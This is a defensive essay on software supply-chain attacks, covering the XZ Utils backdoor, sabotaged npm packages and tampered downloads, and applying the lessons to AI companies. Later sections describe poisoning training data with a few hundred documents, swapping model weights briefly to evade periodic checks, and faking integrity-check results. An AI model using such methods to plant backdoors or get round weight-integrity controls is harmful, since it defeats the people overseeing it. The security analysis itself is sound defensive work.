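In April 2022 someone calling themselves Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was taking too long to be accepted. Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized for his slowness and said that Tan, who had been helping him privately, might take a bigger role. Kumar wrote in June that "the current maintainer lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin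 answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He added that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens then offered sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of his work. On 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Many of the addresses behind these emails never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. It's hard to say how much the pressure mattered. Collin was already considering a bigger role for Tan when Ens first wrote, so it may only have hurried him.

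By the end of 2022 Tan could commit changes directly to the repository. The Intercept (2024) reported that the promotion let Tan add code without anyone else's approval. Tan also took over the releases and had Google's automated testing service send its bug reports to Tan. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, which gave Tan control of the site.

In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's commits, emails and GitHub records. Most of Tan's contribution was documentation and translations, which suited someone who needed a long record of useful work and little scrutiny. Only eight commits were malicious. Przymus and Durieux doubt that anyone could reliably have distinguished Tan from an enthusiastic volunteer, though some of the behaviour looks odd in retrospect.

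### Half a second per login

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time on computers running Debian's development version. On these computers, Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors, was also reporting errors connected with liblzma.

*Backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports how much the backdoor slowed the server. When Freund tried to log in under a username that didn't exist, the server refused him after 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and after 0.807 seconds with it installed. He could also see the delay without logging in. The server program took about half a second to print its help text under the conditions the backdoor required, but about a hundredth of a second when he changed one environment setting. The program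 and the library were the same in both runs, so the delay had to come from code that checked its environment before acting.

The backdoor was harder to study because it stayed inactive when someone started the server from an ordinary terminal and detected some debugging tools. Freund traced the delay to the hidden code's slow search through tables of function names in memory. He had first suspected Debian's own package. On 28 March 2024 he warned Debian and a private list of Linux security teams, and he published his findings the next day.

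Tan had nearly eliminated the memory errors by then. Testers at Red Hat, the company behind the Fedora distribution, had begun to see them on 4 March. On 8 March Tan committed a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection. Tan actually fixed the errors the next day by replacing the files containing the backdoor. Tan said that the original files had been made with random data and that a constant seed (a fixed starting value) would make the new ones easier to reproduce.

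Freund's warning came less than five weeks after the release of 5.6.0, and he might never have looked if the hidden code had searched those tables a little faster. The backdoor had reached Debian's testing and development versions and pre-release versions of Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. They also note that the releases came shortly before new stable versions of Red Hat's and Debian's systems.

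### A payload in the repository and a script in the archive

A reviewer would have questioned a compiled program in a repository of source code, so Tan hid the payload in two compressed files, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma, in the folder of test files. A compression library needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check how it handles bad input. A note in the folder, written before Tan became involved, explained that people had made many of the files by hand and that there was 'no better "source code" than the files themselves'. Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two new files.

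Anyone who built XZ from the repository got a clean library, since nothing there unpacked the payload. The code that did so was in an altered copy of build-to-host.m4, a small build helper script that many projects copy from a shared GNU collection. Tan put the altered copy in the release archives of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The repository's list of files for Git to ignore included the script's name, which helped keep it out of the repository. In his line-by-line analysis, *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox finds the alterations fairly plausible at a glance. They raised the version number, updated the copyright year and added a handful of lines that are hard to understand, as such scripts often are.

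The build began with a configuration step that examines the machine. During this step, the altered script searched the source folder for a file containing a certain pattern of characters, so it never had to name the test file. It repaired the file's deliberate damage, decompressed the contents and ran them as a second script. The second script continued only on 64-bit Linux for Intel-type processors, with the GNU compiler, and only if the machine was building a package in Debian's format or in RPM, the format Fedora uses. It then changed the build instructions so that a later step extracted compiled code from the other test file and linked it into liblzma. Freund suspected that the package condition was meant to hinder investigators, because anyone who compiled the archive by hand would have found nothing wrong.

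OpenSSH, the usual SSH server, doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions (projects that compile free software and package it as a complete system) modify it to notify systemd, the program that manages services, when it has started. The modified server loaded a systemd library, which loaded liblzma. As the server started, liblzma ran a routine that picks the fastest version of a function for the processor. The payload had taken over part of that routine, so it ran before the system locked its table of function addresses, and it redirected the entry for a function that checks login keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

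In June 2023, a contributor called Hans Jansen supplied the code for choosing between functions. Jansen, who has no other presence online, reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the original contribution was part of the plan or a genuine improvement.

The XZ repository contained the backdoor's payload, though people often describe the repository as clean. In a discussion among developers of the GNU programming tools, which starts from Wielaard (2024), *Security warning about xz library compromise*, one participant wrote that the repository "was fine" and that only the distributed version had been subverted. The repository also contained another piece of sabotage, which a user signing as sjw (2024) pointed out on the mailing list where Freund had published. In late February, Tan had added a stray full stop to a short test program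 that the build uses to check whether Linux's Landlock sandbox is available. The full stop kept the program from compiling, so anyone using that build method would silently have got XZ without the sandbox.

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, instead describes the backdoor as embedded in the Git repository and classes the case as a compromised dependency rather than an altered release package. That description is incomplete, as is one that mentions only the release archive, and defenders need to know about both places. Someone who read only the repository would have seen two unreadable files and a misplaced full stop. The archive's extra files included a strange script, but a reader would have had to follow it back to the test folder to learn what it did.

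### Why the archive differed from the repository

The extra file in the archive didn't arouse suspicion because release archives normally contain files that the repository lacks. XZ uses Autoconf, a tool that turns a short description into a long script for adapting the build to each user's machine. The repository contains the description, and the maintainer runs Autoconf and puts the resulting script and its helper files in the archive so that users don't need to install Autoconf. Cox points out that the archive contained many similar helper files that were legitimate.

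Like many projects that use Autoconf, XZ offered several versions of its source for download, according to LWN, a Linux news site. GitHub automatically generates an archive for every release, an exact snapshot of the repository. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that Tan also uploaded four archives by hand, each with a signature file. Only the manual archives contained the altered script.

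*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) lists several good reasons for distributions to use the manual archives. The practice is older than Git, an archive fixes the exact state of a release while a repository can change, and the ready-made files simplify the build. NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, also had a circular dependency. Building XZ from the repository requires Autoconf, and building Autoconf requires XZ, so NixOS had to use the maintainer's archive at that early stage of its build. Some software is available only as an archive. A participant in the GNU discussion gave the example of ncurses, a common library for text-based programs, whose maintainer ran no public repository.

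Debian compiled XZ on its own machines, which Tan did not control. This was in one sense an independent rebuild, but it gave no protection because the machines correctly turned a malicious archive into a malicious library. If ten other organizations had repeated the build from the same archive in the same environment, all ten would have produced the same backdoored library, with the same hash. A second build would have exposed the file swap at SolarWinds, but not Tan's change, which was already in the build's input. The signature on the archive did not help either, because Tan was entitled to sign it.

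### Comparing builds from two sources

The simplest check would be to compare the maintainer's archive with the repository. Somebody proposed this for NixOS, but Malka thinks it doesn't work in practice, because the two often differ for harmless reasons. He would compare the finished programs instead. NixOS would build XZ first from the maintainer's archive, as it has to, and again from GitHub's snapshot once Autoconf is available. If the archive's extra files are only conveniences, the two libraries should match bit for bit.

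Malka tried this with an up-to-date copy of NixOS, and the libraries matched. They matched again with the backdoored version 5.6.1. NixOS doesn't build packages in the Debian or RPM format, so the malicious script had checked the build environment and done nothing. The libraries differed only when Malka set a variable that the script checked for. The library from GitHub's snapshot was 210 kilobytes and the one from the altered archive was 258 kilobytes. The larger one contained a function name known from reports on the backdoor.

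The title of his article therefore somewhat overstates what the experiment showed, as he admits in a footnote. The check would not have flagged the backdoor on NixOS in March 2024. It would have been much more likely to do so on Debian or Fedora, whose normal builds met the backdoor's conditions.

The method also requires untampered builds to be reproducible. Malka rebuilt NixOS's basic packages from 17 points between 2017 and 2023, and XZ was reproducible every time, but at 12 of those points one or two other packages were not. GitHub's snapshot must also be free of tampering, which seems a reasonable assumption, since an attacker would need to compromise GitHub to change it. Finally, the first copy of XZ must not be able to interfere with the second build. Malka considers such an attack possible but extremely complex.

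Malka also describes a different solution. The PostgreSQL project made its release archive reproducible, so anyone can generate the archive from the repository and compare hashes. This seems the better check where it is available, because it would have exposed Tan's script on any machine, whether or not the backdoor became active there. But each project has to do the work itself, and Malka expects adoption to be slow.

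Neither check would help if the maintainer committed the malicious script to the repository. The archive would match the repository, and both of Malka's builds would contain the same backdoor. Tan had commit rights, and nobody had objected when the test files and the stray full stop were committed openly. XZ's chat channel had about ten active members, according to Przymus and Durieux, so few people would have been looking.

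Still, Tan deliberately kept this script out of the repository, presumably because it was more likely to be noticed there. A commit shows which lines changed, with a name and a date, and anyone can read it later. Hardly anyone unpacks a release archive to look for additions. Comparing builds would have forced Tan to put the script where other people might read it, which has some value even though it wouldn't have guaranteed discovery.

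Its value depends on whether anybody reads it. In the GNU discussion, Sandra Loosemore asked whether every change should need a second person's approval. Paul Eggert replied that a determined attacker can easily arrange for the second person to be an accomplice. The accounts that supported Tan make this a practical concern. Florian Weimer added that the developers of glibc, a core Linux library, review each other's changes, but each developer then submits their own, and no technical check ensures that the submitted version is the reviewed one. Someone can therefore introduce a change after review but before the repository records it.

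### Release archives since 2024

Arch Linux began building XZ from the repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor, and the operating system Haiku switched to GitHub's snapshots two days later. Sourceware, which hosts the GNU compiler and related projects, already had machines that automatically created archives for glibc, Valgrind and other projects, and machines that warned when certain generated files didn't match their source. Mark Wielaard of Sourceware proposed that release managers compare their own archives with the automatic ones, a check that would probably have revealed an altered helper script.

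A year later, in March 2025, PostgreSQL had its reproducible archive, but Malka's check for NixOS was still a proof of concept awaiting comment. Many of the other responses that Przymus and Durieux list concern the particular route this backdoor took. Systemd's developers were reducing how many other libraries their own library depends on, and OpenSSH's developers were looking for a way to make the distributions' modification unnecessary. Autoconf's developers were adding syntax checks for test programs like the one Tan broke. Volunteers also wrote tools, including one that scans distribution packages for similar backdoors. At XZ, Collin had to re-examine almost three years of Tan's contributions, and a long-standing contributor became the second maintainer.

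Researchers have since used the case to test other kinds of detection. Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, observe that compiling a program shouldn't involve its test files. Their 177-line prototype, Foreman, records which files each build step opens. Given a rule that the compile step may not open files in XZ's test folder, it reported exactly the two files with the payload. The rule contains nothing about how the backdoor worked, but Pappas and Gazzillo wrote it by hand, already knowing where the payload was. A slightly broader rule that also covered the configuration step would have produced dozens of false alarms, because XZ's configuration legitimately opens test files.

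After SolarWinds, ReversingLabs proposed comparing successive versions of a compiled program. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tests a similar method. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each summarized the differences between liblzma 5.4.7 and the backdoored 5.6.0, then judged both sets of summaries. GPT-5 called the changes malicious from both sets. GPT-5 mini called them malicious when it read GPT-5's summaries, but harmless when it read its own. This is a single, famous example that the models may have read about in training, so a new backdoor would be a fairer test.

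### Files that reviewers cannot read

A reviewer of Tan's test files could see their names and sizes and a plausible description. Opening them would have shown compressed data, which is what a compression library's test files should contain, so more careful reading wouldn't have helped much.

A reviewer could have asked for the program that generated the test files. In March 2024, Tan claimed to have generated the new files from a constant seed. If so, anyone with the program and the seed could have produced the same files and compared hashes. Tan would have had trouble supplying an innocent-looking program whose output contained a backdoor. Nobody seems to have asked, and there was little reason to expect an answer because the folder was full of handmade files.

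Most of the files that determine how an AI model behaves are of this kind, and the old note in XZ's test folder would apply to them too. Suppose an engineer replaces a 40-gigabyte file of training data and describes the change as removing duplicates. A colleague can read a few hundred of the documents, but not all of them. If a deterministic program made the new file from one the company had already approved, the colleague can rerun the program and compare hashes, which is a much better check than reading samples. This doesn't work for data that people wrote or that a company collected from the web, because no program can regenerate it. It doesn't work for newly trained weights either.

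Training data is also a better hiding place than a test folder. Tan's payload did nothing until a script unpacked it, and that script gave defenders something else to find. Foreman's rule works because a compiler doesn't need test files, but a training run has to read its data. A few hundred harmful documents would therefore take effect through the normal, approved process, with no altered script for an auditor to notice.

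## event-stream, colors.js and node-ipc: harmful releases by people with publishing rights

Like Jia Tan with XZ Utils, the people who released harmful versions of event-stream, colors.js, faker.js and node-ipc had the right to publish those packages. All four were popular on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code.

A JavaScript program usually depends on many small packages, which depend on others in turn. Developers tend to specify a range of acceptable versions for each package. Vue CLI, a tool for web developers, accepted any version of node-ipc from 9.2.1 up to the next major release. *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (Russ Cox, research!rsc, 2022) explains that npm picks the newest version in the range on a fresh installation. A new release can therefore be running within minutes on the computers of people who did not choose it.

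### event-stream

Dominic Tarr's event-stream helps programs handle streams of data. By 2018 he had not released a new version for two years, though 3,931 other packages used it. Someone with the username right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr handed over the right to publish on npm. According to the timeline in Grander and Tal's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*, right9ctrl began with a few harmless improvements. On 9 September right9ctrl released version 3.3.6, which added a small dependency called flatmap-stream. The addition looked reasonable because a user had asked for that function in 2015 and Tarr had welcomed the idea. A week later right9ctrl removed the dependency and released the result as 4.0.0. Anyone who read the latest code would have found no trace of flatmap-stream, but programs that required version 3 kept getting 3.3.6.

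flatmap-stream was harmless too until 5 October, when its publisher released version 0.1.1. The malicious code was in the published package, with no corresponding change to the source.

According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code read encrypted data from a file disguised as test data, much as Tan's script did later. The decryption key was the one-line description of the program that imported the package, so on almost every computer the decryption failed and nothing happened. A GitHub user, maths22, tried the descriptions of npm packages until "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet" worked, which was the description of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet. When Copay's developers built a release, the code rewrote a file belonging to another dependency, and the build packed the altered file into the app. There it stole the keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin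 Cash. Copay's developers first said that they had released no affected version, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

The discovery was lucky. On 29 October a developer, Jayden Seric, reported that nodemon, a tool that used event-stream, was showing an odd warning about an outdated encryption function. Another user, Ayrton Sparling, reported the dependency as suspicious on 20 November, 46 days after the malicious release. npm's security team heard about it on 26 November and removed the packages that day, after about 8 million downloads. It also took over event-stream. Tarr couldn't have removed the bad version himself, because he no longer had publishing rights.

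### colors.js and faker.js

Marak Squires wrote colors.js, which colours text in a terminal, and faker.js, which generates made-up data for tests. The Register reported 23 million weekly downloads for colors.js and 2.4 million for faker.js. In the first days of January 2022, Squires published an empty version of faker.js, numbered 6.6.6, and deleted the code and its history from GitHub. By 6 January, npm had restored an earlier version and GitHub had suspended his account, according to a tweet by Squires quoted in Gizmodo. The suspension seems to have been short.

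He then released a version of colors with an endless loop that printed "LIBERTY LIBERTY LIBERTY" and gibberish. Almost 19,000 packages depended on colors directly and at least 42,000 more indirectly, so tools began to break at once and their users filed bug reports. Many first suspected that someone had hijacked the package. BleepingComputer's *Dev corrupts NPM libs 'colors' and 'faker' breaking thousands of apps* reported that Squires had written the change himself and pushed it to both GitHub and npm. An LWN post of the same title (corbet, 2022) described his apparent motive as retaliation against companies that rely on free software without giving anything back. npm reversed his changes.

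### node-ipc

Programs use node-ipc to exchange messages, and in March 2022 it had just over a million downloads a week. Its maintainer, Brandon Nozaki Miller, released version 10.1.1 on 7 March, eleven days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Snyk's *Alert* (2022) reproduces the new code, which looked up the computer's location from its internet address. If the computer was in Russia or Belarus, the code replaced the contents of every file it could reach with a heart emoji. A random check let the code proceed only about three times in eight, so a victim who reran the program to find the cause might have seen nothing. The package's documentation didn't mention any of this.

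About fifteen hours later Miller released a version without the code, probably because somebody had complained on GitHub. Snyk found public reports from people the code had already affected. The same day Miller released version 11.0.0, which put a protest message on users' desktops, as its documentation disclosed. Few people noticed until 15 March, when he added the message to 9.2.2, on the older release line that most projects used. Vue users complained that day, and Unity, which had shipped the message to customers of its game engine, released a fix on 16 March.

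By then the two destructive versions were no longer on npm, though Snyk couldn't tell whether Miller or npm had flagged them. Miller evidently kept his publishing rights, since SafeDep's *Compromised node-ipc on npm* names him as the publisher of the later version 12.0.0.

### Where provenance would have helped

Provenance could have exposed flatmap-stream 0.1.1, because the published code didn't match its source. SLSA uses the case as its example of an attack through a dependency. A provenance record would have shown either an unexpected build platform or different source code, but users would have needed to check the records of indirect dependencies too. The records for event-stream 3.3.6 and Copay could both have been accurate, because event-stream only listed flatmap-stream as a dependency and Copay's developers built their app from their own source on their own machines.

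As with XZ, the attacker could have avoided the mismatch by committing the malicious code to the repository.

A check also has to identify the right repository. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a weakness in the npm system that lets a project's GitHub repository publish releases directly. npm recorded the repository only by name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted it, an attacker could register the old name and publish a new version of the package, with valid provenance for the attacker's repository. A user who expected the old name might have seen nothing wrong. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October 2026, and nobody knows whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

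Provenance for colors, faker and the 2022 versions of node-ipc would have been accurate but would not have exposed the harmful changes. The maintainers put those changes in their own source code and released them in the ordinary way, so hashes, signatures and independent rebuilds would all have matched.

node-ipc has since had the other problem as well. On 14 May 2026 someone published three versions that stole passwords and keys. They used the account of a maintainer who had been inactive on the package for years, and probably got in by registering the expired domain of the maintainer's email address and requesting a password reset, according to Socket's *Popular node-ipc npm Package Infected with Credential Stealer* (2026). The security company Wiz noted that the malware was never in the repository. Here a provenance check could have worked.

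### npm's publishing rules in 2026

npm has tightened its rules mainly against stolen credentials. It began enforcing two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) by default for tokens that can publish, and limited their life to 90 days, as GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) announced. Maintainers can still exempt a token from the second factor for automated releases. Since July 2026 nobody can add a maintainer with an exempt token, and GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with one.

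None of this would have stopped right9ctrl, Squires or Miller, who could have passed every identity check. npm version 12 no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default, but the harmful code in these cases ran when a program loaded the package.

In May 2026, GitHub introduced optional staged publishing for npm, which holds a new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). npm's documentation doesn't require the approver to be a different person from the submitter, so Squires could apparently have approved his own release.

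### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Users can protect themselves by *pinning*, or installing only the exact versions they have already tested. npm can record those versions in a lock file, but Cox points out that npm ignores a tool's own lock file when someone installs the tool. People who installed Amazon's aws-cdk that weekend therefore got the new version of colors, which aws-cdk's developers had never tested. Cox wants npm to install the versions that a package's developers tested, or the closest possible. A new version of colors would then have reached aws-cdk's users only after its developers had tried it. For node-ipc, Snyk recommended a setting that forces a known good version everywhere in a project, including in indirect dependencies.

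Pinning a dependency to one version blocks fixes as well as sabotage, so most developers eventually move to a newer version, often without reading its code. Waiting before updating gives others time to find problems first. According to GitHub, since July 2026 its automatic updater, Dependabot, has by default waited until a release is three days old before proposing a routine update, but it still proposes security fixes immediately.

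Waiting three days before adopting a new release would have been enough to avoid the harmful versions of colors, the destructive versions of node-ipc (which lasted less than a day) and the 2026 versions (which Socket's scanner flagged within about three minutes). Even a month's wait would not have protected against flatmap-stream.

Waiting before installing a new release also helps only if somebody checks the release in the meantime. Thousands of people installed the broken colors.js release immediately, and their complaints warned everyone else. If they had all waited three days, the complaints would have come three days later, unless a scanner or a researcher had found the problem first. Scanners can probably recognize ordinary password-stealing code well enough that this wouldn't matter much, but they seem less likely to catch code that decrypts only in one company's build.

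InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports disagreement over whether delays or signing are the better defence. Signing does not protect against a harmful release by an authorized publisher, because the signature will be valid, but a delay might.

### A second approver and an older copy

A rule that someone else must approve each release would have stopped Squires and Miller, provided the other person read the change and objected. It would also have made node-ipc's twelve listed maintainers an advantage in 2026, when the attacker needed only one neglected account. The rule would have protected event-stream less, because the new maintainer could have used an accomplice or a second account to approve the release. Unless npm imposes the rule, a package's owner decides whether to have it, and an owner planning sabotage can switch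 it off. A package with a single maintainer also has no second person to approve its releases.

Users recovered because someone other than the author held the older versions. Squires could erase faker's history from GitHub, but npm had its own copies and restored one against his wishes. The registry also took event-stream away from right9ctrl. Users can't count on a registry to always step in, so a company that depends heavily on a package would do well to keep its own copy. Open-source licences let the company maintain that copy without the author.

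### A lone publisher and a harmful owner at an AI company

An engineer who can replace the weights on an AI company's public servers without anyone else's approval has the same power that Squires had over colors, but the company can take that power away. It can configure the servers to refuse any weights that a second employee, with separate credentials, hasn't approved. An approval step that the submitter could complete alone would show only that the submitter was present. The company should also cancel the publishing rights of people who no longer use them, given what happened to node-ipc in 2026.

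A second employee may not stop a harmful release that the company's owners want, because that employee works for them. SLSA leaves this problem of trust in the producer out of scope. Users then have to protect themselves, and those who reach a model through the provider's servers usually can't do what npm's users did. The provider decides when the model changes, so customers can't wait three days to see whether others have problems with the new version. A dated version is available only as long as the provider keeps serving it, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that the configuration behind a dated name can change. Snyk worked out what node-ipc 10.1.1 did by comparing it line by line with 10.1.0, but customers of a hosted model can't make that kind of comparison because they don't have the files for either version.

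People who download openly published weights are better off than users of a hosted model because they can keep the old file and test the new one for as long as they like, though they can't read either. For a hosted model, an outside body could hold a copy of the approved weights, or just their hash, and might be able to show that the provider had switched to something else. It couldn't restore the old model, though, because the AI company runs its own servers. npm was able to restore faker because it ran the registry that everyone installed from.

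## Linux Mint and Codecov: files replaced at the point of download

The intruders who attacked Linux Mint in 2016 and Codecov in 2021 arranged for users to download a different file from the good one the developers had published. They did not change the source code or the build. They also had no right to publish releases, unlike Marak Squires and Brandon Nozaki Miller, who sabotaged releases they were entitled to publish.

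Whether comparing hashes exposes such a swap depends on where the correct hash comes from and how often somebody makes the comparison.

### Linux Mint

Linux Mint is a free operating system that people usually install from a single large file called an ISO image. On 20 February 2016, intruders changed the links for one edition, 17.3 Cinnamon, on the project's website to point to a server in Bulgaria. The image there was Linux Mint with added malware that let the attackers control the user's computer remotely. Linux Mint announced the intrusion the same day and said people who had used torrents or a direct link were unaffected. CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the open-source foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, says hundreds of users downloaded the altered image.

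Project leader Clement Lefebvre confirmed in replies to readers that the intruders got in through WordPress, the software behind the project's blog. Readers soon told him that the download pages still led to the altered image. He called this a second attack and shut the server down.

The announcement listed the correct hashes of five images, made with an old method called MD5, and told users to compare them with the hashes of their own files. It called these hashes "signatures", though anyone can compute a hash. The list was also on the website that the intruders had just entered, and one reader asked how anybody could know that it was genuine. *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, a blog post about the attack, points out that a hacker who can change a download link can change the hash too. Encrypting the connection wouldn't have helped, because users would still have received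 the altered page.

Hashes helped to expose the attack, but only because copies of them existed elsewhere. Lefebvre said that the project heard about the problem quickly because people could find contradictory MD5s in many places. One reader in New Zealand followed links labelled with the names of two local mirrors, got the attackers' image both times and noticed that the hash was wrong. But a newcomer who finds a hash beside the download has little reason to look for a second copy.

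A signature would have given better protection. Linux Mint's mirrors already carried a signed list of SHA-256 hashes, but the download page didn't mention it or explain how to check it. According to CNCF, the attackers had access to the website but not to the developers' private keys. Unlike the CCleaner attackers, they therefore couldn't have obtained a valid signature for their own version.

Users also need the right public key to check a signature. If a newcomer had fetched the key from the hacked website, the intruders could have supplied their own key and a matching signature. Someone who had obtained the key earlier, or from a place the intruders didn't control, would have seen the check fail. Existing Mint users probably had the key already, since *Backdoored Linux Mint* identifies it as the one for the project's package repository, and installed systems automatically check the signatures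 on their updates. One reader suggested that long-standing community members sign the project's key with their own keys, so that newcomers could confirm it through people outside the project.

The same blog post warns that it would not be difficult to make a backdoored image with the same MD5 hash as the genuine one. This seems to overstate the danger from an outsider. In the practical attacks on MD5, the attacker has to prepare both of the files that share a hash, and nobody has a practical way to match the hash of a file that someone else has already made. But an insider who helps to make the genuine file could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same MD5 hash, submit the harmless one for review, and swap the files later. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

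### Codecov's Bash Uploader

Codecov's service shows developers how much of their code their tests cover. In 2021 many customers sent it their results with the Bash Uploader, a script that their automated builds downloaded and ran. An attacker found a key to Codecov's Google Cloud storage in a package that Codecov published for customers who run the service themselves. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the attacker used this key to alter the stored script, and customers then downloaded the altered version.

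The attacker added a single line, which Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reproduces. The line sent the attacker the address of the customer's code repository and all the build's environment variables, which commonly include passwords and access keys. The command ran silently, timed out after half a second and ignored errors, so the customer's build would continue normally even if the theft failed.

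Between 31 January and 1 April the malicious version was available during 108 separate periods, or nearly two a day on average. Codecov didn't notice until the morning of 1 April, when a customer reported that the hash of the script downloaded from codecov.io differed from the one Codecov published on GitHub. The comparison revealed the tampering because the stolen key gave access to Codecov's storage at Google but not to its GitHub repository.

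Few customers seem to have been making this comparison. Codecov admitted that it hadn't properly documented the method, and later added that some of its own integrations with other companies' build services hadn't used it either. Four weeks after the discovery, Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI* that Python's developers were also running the script unchecked. Codecov has since added the check to its integrations, and any change to the stored script now alerts its staff.

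Putting a file's hash on a different website isn't enough if the same account can change both the file and the hash. On 19 October 2026 an attacker used a contributor's GitHub account to replace the files in five published releases of a command-line tool from OVHcloud, a French hosting company. The same account could presumably have replaced any hashes stored beside those files. Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026) reports that users were safe if they built the tool from source or verified it against the Go module proxy, a separate service that distributes published code. OVHcloud had not turned on a GitHub setting that prevents releases from being edited after publication.

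### Update servers altered for minutes or hours

Software that updates itself can spread a malicious file quickly. On 2 November 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to the vendor's update storage to upload fake updates for cPGuard, a security program for web hosting servers. About 2,950 servers installed them in a little over 70 minutes, according to *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026). The fake updates ran with full administrator rights and collected passwords and keys.

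On 20 January 2026 attackers used one of the regional update servers of eScan, an Indian antivirus product, to distribute malware for about two hours. Reports conflict on whether the malicious file had a valid signature. The security company Morphisec reported that the attackers had signed it with a compromised eScan certificate, according to the trade magazine Infosecurity. Kaspersky called the signature fake and invalid, according to The Hacker News. A proper signature check before installation would have stopped the file if Kaspersky is right, but not if Morphisec is.

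The attackers who altered the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program, needed far less time. They changed two files for a few minutes at a time, then restored the originals, much as SUNSPOT did on SolarWinds' build server. Investigators from Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant confirmed windows of ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July 2026, and think there were probably others. Copies of the program that checked for updates during a window were directed to the malware, while those that checked before or after it got genuine files.

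A customer of the software company ManageEngine reported the problem on 7 June. ManageEngine's researchers then downloaded the same files from AOMEI's servers and got only clean ones. The researchers caught the attackers in July, after starting to monitor the servers continuously. AOMEI first suggested that someone had altered the files in transit, and later said that its initial review had found no evidence of a breach, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026).

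The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) reports tampering from 05:40 to 05:50, from 08:33 to 08:39 and from 10:35 to 10:40. An occasional audit would have achieved little. Even an auditor who downloaded the files every hour on the hour and half hour would have missed all three windows.

Even continuous monitoring can fail if the attackers choose who gets the malicious file. From June 2025, attackers hijacked the update process of the text editor Notepad++ for "certain targeted users", according to its developer, Don Ho. He told Reuters that other users who updated during the same period did not receive malicious files. An auditor's computer would probably have received only clean updates.

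Each computer therefore has to check every copy it downloads. AOMEI's program did this, but it took the expected hash from the same unsigned file that named the download. The attackers edited that file to list their own package and its hash.

### Checking weights when a server loads them

An AI company may load the same model weights onto its servers thousands of times, because it runs many copies of the model and starts new servers when demand rises or old ones fail. Suppose it records the SHA-256 hash of the weights its evaluators approved and checks the file in central storage against that hash every Monday. On Tuesday, an engineer replaces the stored file, restarts a few servers, and restores the original ten minutes later. The next check finds the correct file, but the restarted servers keep running the altered weights from memory until someone restarts them again.

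If every server had hashed the weights as it loaded them and stopped when the hash was wrong, the engineer's servers would not have started. This check would add a little time. At an assumed two gigabytes a second, hashing 1,000 gigabytes takes a little over eight minutes, and a server can hash several parts of a large model at once.

The expected hash has to come from a record that the people who manage the storage and servers can't edit. A hash kept in the same folder as the weights would give about as much protection as AOMEI's did. The record also needs to cover everything that determines what the model computes. If the company quantizes the weights after evaluation, the record needs the quantized file's hash. It should also cover any adapters, small files of additional weights that change a model's behaviour without changing the main file.

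A simple list of approved hashes isn't quite enough. After it was attacked, Codecov recommended a check in which the customer's computer reads the version number from the downloaded script and fetches the published hash for that version to compare (Hu, 2021, *Validating the Bash Script on CI*). An altered script would fail, but an attacker could serve a genuine old version with a known flaw and it would pass. Similarly, an engineer could put back an older model with weaker safeguards if the servers accepted any hash that the company had ever approved. The record should therefore state which model each service is supposed to be running now.

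### Who controls the record and the check

Whenever the company approves a new model, someone has to add its hash to the record, and anyone who can do this alone can approve an altered model. Requiring two people to review each entry is the obvious precaution. The company could also make old entries impossible to change, as OVHcloud has now done with its releases, and send each new entry to an outside body straight away. If anyone later rewrote the company's copy, it would no longer match the outside one, much as the attackers' Linux Mint image did not match the copies of the hashes kept in various places. These last two measures would protect an entry only from later changes, so they would also preserve an entry made for an altered model.

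The checking program is another weak point, because it runs on the servers it is supposed to check. An administrator with full control of a server could make the program report a match whatever the server had loaded. Similarly, the eScan malware blocked the antivirus from updating and kept setting the date of the last update to the current date, so that the product would appear to be working.

Running the check on a separate machine solves only part of this, because that machine can hash the file in storage, but customers get their answers from the copy in the server's memory. Having different teams control the servers and the checking program would help somewhat, especially if the results went to a log that neither team could edit and a missing result counted as a failure. As with training data, an administrator might still give the checking program one file and load another.

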